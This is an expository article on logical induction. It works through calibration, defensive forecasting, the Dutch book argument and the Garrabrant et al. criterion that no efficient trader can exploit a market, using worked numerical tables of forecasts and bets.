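# Logical induction as calibration against efficient traders, and how it compares with outcome indistinguishability

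## Calibrated forecasts, bets, and claims that only proof can settle

Logical induction is a method for putting probabilities on mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the condition that defines the method and an algorithm that satisfies it. The condition treats the probabilities as prices and requires that no betting strategy a computer can work out in reasonable time can make unlimited profit at those prices while risking only a limited sum.

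The logical induction criterion is related to older standards in statistics. Statisticians have long asked forecasters to be calibrated, and if a forecaster isn't, someone can make money by betting against the forecasts. Computer scientists have more recently proposed a related standard, outcome indistinguishability, which requires that no efficient test can tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random according to the forecasts. Each standard can be described as a contest between the forecaster and an opponent looking for flaws in the forecasts, and how demanding it is depends largely on how capable the opponent is allowed to be.

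### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the claims she gives probability p, a fraction of about p turn out true. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) proposed testing rain forecasts by taking all the days when the forecast probability was close to some value and comparing that value with the fraction of those days on which it rained. In practice, forecasters round to a fixed list of values, such as multiples of ten percent, so that the same forecast comes up often enough to check.

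Here are six days of weather and three forecasters.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain (1 = yes) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cara | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Ann is calibrated because it rained every time she was certain of rain and never when she ruled it out. Ben is also calibrated, because he gave 0.5 on six days and it rained on three of them. Foster and Hart (2023) compare these two forecasts to show how differently two calibrated forecasters can perform. Cara is not calibrated, because it rained every time she gave 0.9 and never when she gave 0.1. Her numbers follow an example in *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011).

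The calibration score is the average, over all days, of the squared difference between the day's forecast and the frequency of rain on all days with that same forecast. Ann and Ben score 0 and Cara scores 0.01. If we instead compare each forecast with that day's actual weather, the average squared error is 0 for Ann, 0.01 for Cara and 0.25 for Ben. Cara's forecasts are therefore more useful than Ben's for planning a picnic, even though Ben is better calibrated.

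So calibration is a minimum requirement, and Ben meets it only because the check pools all six days. On the odd days, he forecast 0.5 and it rained every time. Foster and Vohra describe the obvious fix: choose a collection of rules for selecting days (every second day, every day after a dry one) and require calibration on the days each rule selects. The richer the collection, the harder it is for a lazy forecaster to pass.

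### Forecasting as a game with money

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2018), in *Defensive Forecasting*, treat forecasting as a game of repeated rounds. Each round runs as follows.

1. The forecaster announces a probability p.
2. A bettor, whom they call Skeptic, chooses a stake s.
3. Nature reveals the outcome y, which is 1 or 0.

The stake s is the number of shares the bettor buys at price p, and a negative s means that she sells. Each share pays 1 dollar if the outcome y is 1 and nothing otherwise, so her capital changes by s(y − p). At a price of 0.30, a buyer of one share gains 70 cents if it rains and loses 30 cents if it stays dry, and a seller's gains and losses are the reverse. The bettor begins with 1 dollar and may never take a stake that could push her capital below zero.

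The bettor's capital measures how badly the forecasts have done. If outcomes occur with the announced probabilities, every bet has an average gain of zero, since a buyer wins 1 − p with probability p and loses p with probability 1 − p. A classical inequality then implies that her capital has at most a 1/C chance of ever reaching C times its starting value. If she turns 1 dollar into 20, either the forecasts were wrong or something happened that had at most a one-in-twenty chance. Vovk and colleagues also cite a converse by the mathematician Jean Ville. When the forecasts imply that an event has a probability below ε, some betting strategy multiplies the bettor's capital by more than 1/ε if the event happens. Betting is therefore as powerful a test as the usual statistical practice of rejecting a hypothesis when something improbable under it occurs.

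Miscalibration is one of the faults a bettor can profit from. If claims priced at 30 cents come true 80 percent of the time, a bettor who buys one share of each makes 50 cents a share on average.

### A sequence that defeats every fixed rule

Dawid proved in 1982 that a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, must assign probability zero to being miscalibrated. He doubted, but did not rule out, that some system of probabilities could be calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes.

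No deterministic forecasting method can stay calibrated whatever nature does. Oakes (1985) proved this in a few lines in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. In his proof, rain is random, but its true chance always differs from the forecast. If the forecast is 80 percent, for example, the true chance is 20 percent. Dawid replied in the same journal with a version that doesn't need chance, in which the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise.

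For example, under a sensible rule from Dawid's 1982 paper, the forecast after n rounds is (r + 1)/(n + 2), where r is the number of rounds that came out 1. A bettor treats this forecast as the price of a share, buying one whenever the price is below one half and selling one otherwise.

| Round | Forecast | Outcome | Bettor | Bettor's capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0 | sells | $1.50 |
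| 2 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 | 1 | buys | $2.17 |
| 3 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0 | sells | $2.67 |
| 4 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 1 | buys | $3.27 |
| 5 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0 | sells | $3.77 |
| 6 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 | 1 | buys | $4.34 |
| 7 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 0 | sells | $4.84 |
| 8 | 4/9 ≈ 0.44 | 1 | buys | $5.39 |
| 9 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 0 | sells | $5.89 |
| 10 | 5/11 ≈ 0.45 | 1 | buys | $6.44 |

Grouping the forecasts by value shows that they are badly calibrated, though a crude comparison of averages would reveal little wrong, since the forecasts average about 0.46 and half of the outcomes are 1. The forecaster gave 0.50 five times, and the outcome was 0 every time. Her other five forecasts were all lower, averaging 0.41, and the outcome was 1 every time.

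A cleverer rule would do no better, because whatever the rule, every event it gives a probability below one half happens and no other event does. At least one of these two groups of forecasts must grow forever, and its average forecast differs from the actual frequency by at least one half. The bettor makes at least 50 cents in every round. Nature can do this to any deterministic rule, because anyone who knows the rule can compute its next forecast in advance. Belot proved in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* that every forecasting rule fails this high-or-low check on "typical" sequences, in the topological sense that the sequences on which it passes form a negligible set.

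There are two ways around this. The forecaster can draw each forecast at random, so that the outcome cannot depend on the number drawn. Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that, for every sequence of outcomes, a suitable rule of this kind is almost certain to be calibrated. Alternatively, we can restrict the tests to betting strategies whose stake changes only slightly when the price changes slightly. This excludes the bettor in the table, who jumps from buying to selling at exactly one half.

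### Uncertainty that thinking can remove

A forecaster has to wait to find out whether it will rain tomorrow, but she may be able to settle a mathematical claim by reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a computer whose program someone knows but whose output she does not. She may be unsure because the input came from a coin toss she did not see, and no amount of thought will reveal how the coin fell. Or she may be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, which she could work out by thought alone but has not.

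Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact that already follows from what one knows, because one has not done the computation or found the proof. Mathematicians work with it all the time. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, for example, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Some such judgments are plainly better than others. A person who feels almost sure, for no reason, that the 10^100th digit of pi is a 9 is reasoning badly. The sensible probability is ten percent until someone finds a way to compute that digit.

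Ordinary probability theory does not allow a probability of ten percent for the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, the claim holds in every logically possible case, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The claim must then be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument gives the denial probability 1 and the claim probability 0. In general, every theorem gets probability 1 and every refutable claim gets 0, however hard the proof. If the twin prime conjecture follows from the axioms, it would have had probability 1 before Zhang's result, so that result could not have counted as evidence for it.

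### The Dutch book argument

The best-known defence of the laws of probability is an argument about betting, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s. In Dawid's statement of it, your probability for a claim is π if you would consider a bet that pays you c(A − π) fair. Here A is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and someone else may choose c, positive or negative. This is the payoff of the forecasting game, with c as the number of shares. A Dutch book is a set of such bets, each fair by your own prices, on which you lose money in every possible case. You can avoid Dutch books only if your prices obey the laws of probability.

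A reasoner prices the claim "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" at 10 cents, meaning she will buy or sell at that price a share that pays a dollar if the claim is true. If the digit is a 7, a bookie buys a share from her and collects a dollar. If it is not, the bookie sells her a share and never pays out. The digit could not have been different, so her loss is certain in either case. The only price that protects her is $1 if the claim is true and $0 if it is false. The Dutch book argument therefore requires logical omniscience, which is certainty about every logical consequence of what one accepts.

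The Dutch book test fails for a digit of pi in a way that it does not for the weather. A bookie with a good barometer may win money from a weather forecaster, but she does not have a Dutch book, because she would have lost in some possible cases. With pi there is only one possible case, so "certain loss" means only that the loss follows from the axioms, even if neither party knows it. A bookie who has not computed the digit cannot tell whether to buy or sell, so she has no reliable way to collect her sure profit.

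Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, considers a person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory of personal probability, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. They also credit Good with the requirement that a method for refining beliefs about logic should at least be computable, which Hacking and, in 1990, Ellery Eells discussed in depth.

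One proposal, a version of which Hacking made, is to suspend the law about implication until the reasoner has proved the implication. This removes the absurd demand, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that it leaves open what her probabilities should be in the meantime. Take a long-running program and two claims, that its output on input 7 is 0 and that its output on input 7 is 1. The reasoner could price both claims at 1 dollar until the program halts, and only then correct herself. A bookie who notices that the claims exclude each other can profit without knowing the output. The bookie sells the reasoner one share of each for 2 dollars in total and pays out at most 1 dollar. The reasoner loses at least 1 dollar, and she could have foreseen this with modest computing power.

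The bookie who exploits the two claims and the bookie who would need the digit of pi differ in how much computing they have to do. Computer scientists usually separate feasible from infeasible computation by whether it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. For an input of size 100, n² is 10,000 steps, while an algorithm whose work doubles with each unit of size needs about 10^30, which is why theorists use "efficient" to mean "computable in polynomial time".

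Garrabrant and colleagues describe their criterion as a weakening of the Dutch book condition that counts only the strategies of efficient bookies against the reasoner. Making this precise requires deciding what a bookie may hold, when a bet on an unproven claim pays, and how to treat a sentence that refers to its own price. The underlying question is what should replace "no bookie can beat you" when neither the reasoner nor the bookie can compute everything.

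## Defensive forecasting: choosing a price at which a known bettor cannot gain

The bettor who won on the adversarial sequence switches abruptly from buying to selling at a price of one half. Suppose instead that a bettor must announce in advance how many shares she will buy at each price, and that this number must vary continuously with the price. The forecaster can then always find a price at which the bettor gains nothing, whatever the outcome. Vovk and colleagues proved this in 2005 and call the method defensive forecasting.

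### The theorem

The game differs from the earlier one in the order of moves. Each round runs as follows.

1. The bettor (Skeptic) announces a continuous function S, where S(p) is her stake at price p.
2. The forecaster announces p.
3. Nature reveals the outcome y, and the bettor's capital changes by S(p)(y − p).

The bettor may choose a new function every round based on everything that has happened, and she may go into debt. Nature sees the price before choosing the outcome. Even so, the forecaster can set prices so that the bettor's capital never increases.

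The proof has three cases. If S(p) = 0 at some price, the forecaster announces that price, and the bettor buys nothing and gains nothing. If S is positive at every price, the forecaster announces 1, and the bettor pays a dollar for each share, the most a share can pay. If S is negative at every price, the forecaster announces 0, and the bettor gives away shares. No other case is possible, because a continuous function that is positive at one price and negative at another must be zero at some price in between. The proof fails for the jumping bettor because her stake goes from +1 to −1 without passing through zero.

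### Two bettors and the price between them

One function S can represent many bettors, since the forecaster only needs to add up their stakes. Suppose Dan buys 2(0.7 − p) shares at price p and Eve buys 0.2 − p. Dan buys below 70 cents and sells above it, and Eve's threshold is 20 cents. If the forecaster announced a price of 70 cents so that Dan could not gain, Eve would sell half a share and gain 35 cents whenever the outcome was 0.

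Together they buy 1.6 − 3p shares, which is zero at p = 0.533. At that price Dan buys a third of a share from Eve, so the two bet only with each other. Dan gains 15.6 cents from Eve if the outcome is 1 and loses 17.8 cents to her if it is 0.

This does not yet protect the forecaster from each bettor separately. If the outcome is 1 in every round, the forecast stays at 0.533, and Dan collects 15.6 cents a round forever while Eve goes deeper into debt. We can fix this by restoring the rule that no bettor may risk more than she has. We divide 1 dollar among the bettors, giving bettor i a share w, and let each one bet only with her own money. By the theorem, the total never rises above 1 dollar, and since nobody's money falls below zero, nobody holds more than 1 dollar. A bettor who started with w can therefore multiply her money by at most 1/w, however long the game lasts.

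The list of bettors may be infinite, with starting capitals of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The tenth bettor then starts with 1/1,024 of a dollar and can never multiply it by more than 1,024. The total stake must remain continuous, which it does if each bettor stakes at most one share per dollar she has.

Giving the bettors starting capital also makes the forecasts adjust to past outcomes. If Dan and Eve scale their stakes to their money and the outcome keeps being 1, Eve loses money and bets less, so the price rises towards Dan's 0.70. It will not go higher, because nobody in this market would buy above that price.

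### Bettors who enforce calibration

To be calibrated, a forecaster has to defend against bettors who would grow rich if its forecasts were miscalibrated. For forecasts near 0.30, let I(p) be a weight on the price p that equals 1 at p = 0.30 and falls linearly to 0 at 0.28 and 0.32. A bettor who suspects that claims priced around 0.30 are underpriced buys εI(p) shares for every dollar she has, where ε is small and at most 1/2. Each round multiplies her money by 1 + εI(p)(y − p), where y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so she can never go broke.

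Her money has grown by a factor of at most 1/w. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 + t) is at least t − t² when t lies between −1/2 and 1/2, gives

ε ΣI(p)(y − p) − ε² ΣI(p) ≤ ln(1/w),

where the sums run over all rounds so far. Write N for ΣI(p), which is roughly the number of forecasts near 0.30. Dividing by εN gives

ΣI(p)(y − p) / N ≤ ln(1/w)/(εN) + ε.

The left side is the amount by which the frequency of 1s exceeds the forecasts, averaged over forecasts near 0.30. If the bettor started with a thousandth of a dollar and ε is 0.02, the excess is at most 0.055 after 10,000 such forecasts. A second bettor who sells when this one buys limits the error in the other direction. Adding bettors with smaller ε and with weights centred on other prices gives calibration at every price, to any desired accuracy.

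The weight may also depend on what the forecaster knows before each round. A bettor who buys at prices near 0.5, but only on odd days, would have profited from Ben's constant forecast of 0.5. To defend against her, a forecaster must give different forecasts on odd and even days. Vovk, in *Predictions as statements and decisions*, calls this sensitivity to available information "resolution". He notes that forecasts may have good calibration and good resolution and still fail when tested on price and information together, so the bettors' weights should depend on both.

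### A general algorithm and its error bound

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives a version of the method that works without tracking separate fortunes. The forecaster chooses a list of tests Φ(p), each a continuous function of the forecast (and, if she likes, of other information). After each round she multiplies every entry by the error y − p to get a list F. She wants the running total V of these lists to stay small, because a large entry in V means that her errors follow a pattern that one of the tests detects.

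Measure the size |V| of a list by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and write V·F for the sum of the products of matching entries. After round T,

|V_T|² = |V_{T−1}|² + 2 V_{T−1}·F_T + |F_T|².

The forecaster chooses p so that the cross term, 2 V_{T−1}·F_T, is zero or negative whether the outcome is 1 or 0. If she does this in every round, |V_T|² is at most the sum of the |F_t|². If no |F_t| exceeds M, that sum is at most M²T, so the average error |V_T|/T is at most M/√T. Perdomo and Recht assume nothing about how the outcomes arise.

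Such a price exists because V_{T−1}·F_T equals S(p)(y − p), where

S(p) = Σ Φ(p)·Φ(p_s)(y_s − p_s),

and the sum runs over the past rounds s. This has the form of a bettor's gain, so the theorem applies. Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, in *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, had already identified the bettor in question. If she starts with nothing and stakes 2S(p) in every round, her capital after T rounds is exactly |V_T|² minus the sum of the |F_t|², so keeping her capital at or below zero is the same as proving the bound.

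Perdomo and Recht find the price by checking the two ends and then searching between them.

1. If S(1) ≥ 0, forecast 1.
2. Otherwise, if S(0) ≤ 0, forecast 0.
3. Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Evaluate S at the midpoint, keep the half of the interval in which the sign changes, and repeat.

Twenty steps of bisection locate the price to within a millionth. The bound remains of order 1/√T if the forecaster stops at a price where S is only close to zero, as long as she tightens the tolerance as the game goes on.

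The product Φ(p)·Φ(p_s) measures how similarly the tests treat the forecasts p and p_s. In one version that Vovk and colleagues tried, this similarity is a bell curve in the distance between p and p_s, so S(p) is a sum of past errors, weighted most heavily toward those made at prices near p. The forecaster looks for a price around which her past errors cancel. On 1,000 random bits, this rule gave almost the same forecasts as Laplace's rule, which is close to the running frequency of 1s. When 1,000 zeros followed, its forecasts dropped fairly quickly. When 1,000 ones came after that, its forecasts rose but stayed near 0.5 for a while on the way.

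The bound is useful only if the tests are well chosen. Suppose the forecaster uses a single test that always equals 1, so she just has to match the overall frequency of 1s. If she starts with 0 and settles ties in favour of 0, the algorithm repeats the last outcome, and her average forecast differs from the actual frequency by at most 1/T. On the six days of alternating weather from the previous section, she would forecast 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 while the weather went 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Every forecast would be certain and wrong, although their average, 1/2, would equal the frequency of 1s.

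The tests can extend to every function of the forecast with slope at most 1 and values between −1 and 1. The smooth calibration error is the largest total error when the errors are weighted by one of these functions, and defensive forecasting keeps it to the order of √T. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, proved that no forecaster can guarantee a better order. Their adversary tosses coins that favour 1 when the outcomes so far have exceeded the forecasts and 0 when they have fallen short. To reduce her accumulated error, a forecaster has to move her forecasts away from the true chances, and a test that weights her errors by 1/2 − p, where p is the forecast, detects this. If she lets the error grow to √T/3, the adversary repeats one outcome for the rest of the game so that she can never reduce it.

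A forecaster who must meet several requirements can combine the tests for each into one list. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) sets each forecast where the combined gain of two "auditors" changes sign. One auditor tests for errors that a learning algorithm could have predicted, and the other tests for errors correlated with the forecasts themselves. The method maintains one learning algorithm, while the rival methods in the paper's experiments maintained a hundred and took 20 to 66 times as long per round.

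### The adversarial sequence again

Suppose the forecaster starts with a forecast of 0.50 and runs the algorithm against Dawid's adversary, who makes the outcome 1 only when the forecast is below one half. The forecaster uses two tests, the constant 1 and 2p − 1, which is negative when the forecast p is below one half and positive when it is above. The last two columns show the running totals after each round.

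| Round | Forecast | Outcome | Total of (y − p) | Total of (2p − 1)(y − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 | −1.38 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.34 | −1.48 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0 | −0.27 | −1.62 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.31 | −1.72 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0 | −0.28 | −1.83 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 | −1.92 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0 | −0.28 | −2.01 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.29 | −2.09 |

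Before round 4, for example, S(p) = −0.25 − 1.375(2p − 1), which is zero at p ≈ 0.41. After ten rounds, the combined size of the two totals is 2.1, below the bound of √20 ≈ 4.5.

The forecasts swing from one side of one half to the other, and their distance from one half shrinks roughly as 0.25/√t in round t, to about 0.008 at round 1,000 and 0.0025 at round 10,000. Vovk and colleagues also conclude that forecasts against their own calibration bettors must tend to one half.

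The forecasts still fail the exact test, which separates those below one half from the rest, and the jumping bettor still makes at least 50 cents a round. A sliding bettor instead buys 10(0.5 − p) shares, selling when this is negative, up to a limit of one share either way. The table gives each bettor's gain per round when the forecasts alternate between a fixed distance below one half and the same distance above it.

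| Distance from one half | Jumping bettor | Sliding bettor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| 0.01 | $0.51 | $0.051 |
| 0.001 | $0.501 | $0.005 |

The sliding bettor's profit per round shrinks to zero as the distance does. Over 10,000 rounds she makes about $250, or 2.5 cents a round, while the jumping bettor makes over $5,000. A steeper slope would only delay the decline. Because the sliding bettor stakes a fixed number of shares however much money she has, her total winnings can still grow with √T, unlike those of the bettors with limited capital.

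Whether this counts as passing depends on who uses the forecasts. Vovk and colleagues point out that an observer who can measure the forecasts only to finite precision will not detect the fault. If the forecaster rounded to the nearest ten percent, every forecast after the first few dozen rounds would be 50 percent, and the outcome would be 1 half the time. Ji and Gu add that tiny changes in the forecasts can greatly change the result of the exact test. When half the outcomes are 1, forecasting 1/2 in every round gives zero calibration error, but shifting each forecast by a different tiny amount puts every round in its own group and raises the error to the order of T.

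They also describe calibration distance, the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the run above, moving all of the first 10,000 forecasts to exactly one half would change them by about 50 in total, or 0.005 per forecast. The best guarantee they cite, for a deterministic forecaster facing any sequence, is a distance of at most 2√T + 1 after T forecasts.

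This does not help a person who acts on a threshold. Someone who carries an umbrella exactly when the forecast is at least 0.5 would, on Dawid's sequence, carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every wet one. Vovk defends continuity by arguing that many regard it as a precondition for computability. If a price arrives as an endless decimal, a program that has read 0.4999 cannot determine whether the price is below one half or equal to it. The defence is weaker when the forecaster announces finite decimals, since any computer can compare those with one half.

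### Smearing a bettor who jumps

The other way to get around Dawid's sequence was to draw each forecast at random. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) showed that this method follows from the continuous one. It replaces the bettor's stake at each price with an average of her stakes at nearby prices, with weights that change continuously as the price moves. The averaged stake is continuous in the price, so the forecaster can find a price at which a bettor using it gains essentially nothing. The forecaster then uses the weights at that price as probabilities to draw one of the nearby prices.

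We can smooth the jumping bettor's stake so that it slides from +1 at a price of 0.499 to −1 at 0.501. The smoothed stake is zero at 0.5, where the two prices have equal weights, so the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between them. If the outcome is 1 and was fixed before the toss, half the time the bettor buys at 0.499 and gains 50.1 cents, and half the time she sells at 0.501 and loses 49.9 cents. Her average gain is a tenth of a cent, and it is the same if the outcome is 0. By narrowing the gap between the prices from round to round, the forecaster can keep the bettor's total expected gain arbitrarily small. When there are two possible outcomes, the forecaster never needs more than two prices, and they can be arbitrarily close together.

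The coin toss has to stay secret until nature has moved, because nature could otherwise apply Dawid's rule to the price drawn. A continuous forecaster can reveal its price before nature moves. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) showed that continuous calibration holds even when the people whose actions are being forecast respond to the forecasts.

Perdomo and Recht obtain randomised forecasts more simply, by rounding the continuous forecasts at random to a grid. On a grid with steps of 0.05, the forecaster would report 0.89 as 0.90 with probability 0.8 and as 0.85 with probability 0.2, which keeps the average at 0.89. With about T^(1/3) steps, the total error at each grid value is at most of order T^(2/3). According to Ji and Gu, other researchers have since improved slightly on that order for exact calibration and have proved that no method can do better than about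 T^0.54. Exact calibration is therefore harder to guarantee than smooth calibration, where the error can be kept to order √T, even if the forecaster may randomise.

### How strong the bettor may be

With two outcomes, finding the price takes a few evaluations of S. A sign change is no longer enough when there are more outcomes, so Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem instead, much as the logical induction algorithm does to price many sentences at once. Computing the price can then be hard. Perchet, in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013), reports a result of Hazan and Kakade that such a forecaster could be used to find approximate Nash equilibria of games, a problem with no known efficient general method.

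The forecaster also has to work out what the bettor would do at several prices before naming one, so she needs somewhat more computing power than the bettor. For any computable, continuous bettor, there is a computable forecaster who can prevent the bettor from gaining. Vovk credits the idea behind the theorem to Leonid Levin, who in 1976 applied it to a universal test, which is at least as severe, up to a constant factor, as every test in a very broad class. Levin proved that some forecast passes this test whatever the outcome. But Péter Gács later showed that no program can compute such a forecast, at least when the possible outcomes include all the natural numbers. A computable forecaster must therefore limit herself to a narrower class of opponents.

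## The logical induction criterion: markets, traders and exploitation

In defensive forecasting, a bettor learns the outcome after every round, so she always knows how much money she has. A mathematical claim may take centuries to settle, or never be settled, and until then nobody knows what a share in it is worth. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a bettor's shares in every way that the proofs so far leave open. A bettor exploits the market if her losses stay bounded under all of these valuations while her gains under some of them grow without bound. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient bettor exploits it.

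### Markets, proofs and plausible worlds

A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. The list for day n gives every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, a price between 0 and 1. The price of sentence A on day n, written P_n(A), is read as the probability that a reasoner gives A on that day. Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner filling in a large spreadsheet, with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. They require her to write her probabilities down to separate what she already believes from what she could work out. Most people know at once that "1+1+1+1 is even" is true, but they have to count when the row of ones is long.

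The deductive process takes the place of nature. It is a computable procedure that publishes a finite list of sentences each day, and each list includes everything on the previous day's list. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Another example is a public database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. The deductive process may take years to settle a claim that the market priced today, and it never settles an independent sentence, one that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

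A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence on that day's list true and respects the logical connectives, so that "A and B" is true exactly when A and B both are, and similarly for "or" and "not". A plausible world can be mathematically wrong. For example, the rules for the connectives don't determine whether "1+1=2" is true, so a world in which it is false remains plausible until the deductive process publishes something that rules that world out.

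The standard is this lenient so that a reasoner can apply it. For any finite set of sentences, she can check each combination of true and false and discard those that contradict the published list, but she has no general way to tell whether a world agrees with everything the axioms imply. As the list grows, fewer worlds remain plausible, and a claim is settled once all the remaining worlds agree on it.

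### Traders

A trader is a bettor who submits a trading strategy every day. Her strategy for day n gives a formula for her stake in each of a finite number of sentences. The formula may use the price of any sentence on any day through day n. It may combine these prices with rational numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and computing 1/max(1, x). All such formulas are continuous, so, as in defensive forecasting, there are prices at which the trader gains essentially nothing.

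The trader also has a cash account. If she buys three shares of A at 40 cents and sells two shares of B at 30 cents, she spends a net 60 cents, and her holdings are 3A − 2B − 0.60. Her net worth in a given world is the value of these holdings when each share is worth $1 if its sentence is true in that world and nothing if it is false.

| Sentence | Price | Trade | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1+1=2 | $0.90 | buys 4 shares | −$3.60 |
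| 1+1≠2 | $0.05 | sells 3 shares | +$0.15 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | $0.98 | sells 1 share | +$0.98 |

The trader has spent $2.47. Suppose the deductive process has published "1+1=2" but has not settled Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Her four shares of "1+1=2" are worth $4, and she owes nothing on the three false shares she sold. She owes $1 on the last share if the conjecture is true. Her plausible net worths for the day are therefore 53 cents in the plausible worlds where the conjecture is true and $1.53 in those where it is false.

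A trader can profit from a strategy that doesn't depend on what a sentence means. One strategy in the paper compares the price of a sentence A with the price of "not not A". If A is d dollars cheaper, the trader buys d shares of A and sells d shares of "not not A". At prices of 40 and 50 cents, it buys a tenth of a share of A for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not A" for 5 cents. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the trader keeps 1 cent in all of them.

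A trader is efficient if a computer can write out her strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The strategy consists of formulas that take the market's prices as inputs, so she doesn't have to compute those prices, which may take far longer than the time she has.

### Exploitation

A trader exploits a market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Formally, the set of the trader's net worths on every day, in every world that is plausible on that day, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

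Suppose a market keeps the price of "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the deductive process first publishes the sentence on day 100, her plausible net worth changes as follows.

| Day | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 50 | −$25.00 | $25.00 |
| 99 | −$49.50 | $49.50 |
| 100 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 1,000 | $500.00 | $500.00 |

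For the first 99 days, worlds in which the sentence is false remain plausible, and in those worlds she has lost everything she paid. From day 100 on, every share she has bought is worth a dollar, and she gains 50 cents a day. If publication came on a later day t, she would still exploit the market, because she would have risked less than t/2 dollars.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an example in which no share ever pays out. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten shares of B at 30 cents each, for $5 in total.

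| World | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | $20 | $15 |
| only A true | $10 | $5 |
| only B true | $10 | $5 |
| neither true | $0 | −$5 |

Once the deductive process publishes "A or B", the worlds in the last row are no longer plausible, and she is at least $5 ahead in every remaining world. If the market keeps these prices, she can exploit it by repeating the purchase every day. If a share paid a dollar only when its own sentence appeared on the list, she would be down $5 forever, even though the prices were plainly wrong.

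The same rule applies to the bookie who sold a reasoner two claims for a dollar each, one that a program outputs 0 on input 7 and the other that it outputs 1. While the deductive process has published nothing about the program, a world in which both claims are true is plausible, and the bookie's profit in that world is zero. Once the process publishes that the claims can't both be true, she is at least $1 ahead in every plausible world, even if the program is still running.

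A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for every deductive process, some computable market satisfies the criterion.

The criterion allows a trader to win any amount, as long as her winnings have some upper bound. In the game with starting capital, a bettor who began with w dollars could never hold more than 1 dollar. By contrast, a market could price "1+1=2" at 50 cents for a million days, lose $500,000 to a trader who buys a share a day, and still be a logical inductor if it priced the sentence properly afterwards. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days, such as setting every price to 0 on day 23, never affects whether a market is a logical inductor. The criterion is therefore a long-run standard and guarantees nothing about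 the prices on any particular day.

### Why losses must have a limit

Some invented examples of traders show what the clauses of the definition do. Suppose a new claim appears each day at a price of 50 cents, the deductive process settles it before the next one appears, and the claims turn out true or false like tosses of a fair coin. A trader buys one share of the first claim, doubles her purchase after each loss, and returns to one share after each win. Every run of losses ends with a win that leaves her 50 cents ahead, so her winnings seem to grow forever.

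But ten losses in a row cost her $511.50, and twenty cost more than $500,000. Longer and longer losing runs occur as the days go by, and some cost her more than everything she has won. Her losses have no limit, so she does not exploit the market. If she limited them by giving up after ten in a row, each run would bring her 50 cents with probability 1,023/1,024 and cost her $511.50 with probability 1/1,024, which averages to zero.

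If the claims are never false more than ten times in a row, her losses have a limit, and she does exploit the market by doubling. She should count as exploiting it, because after ten false claims in a row the next one is certain to be true, so a price of 50 cents is a mistake.

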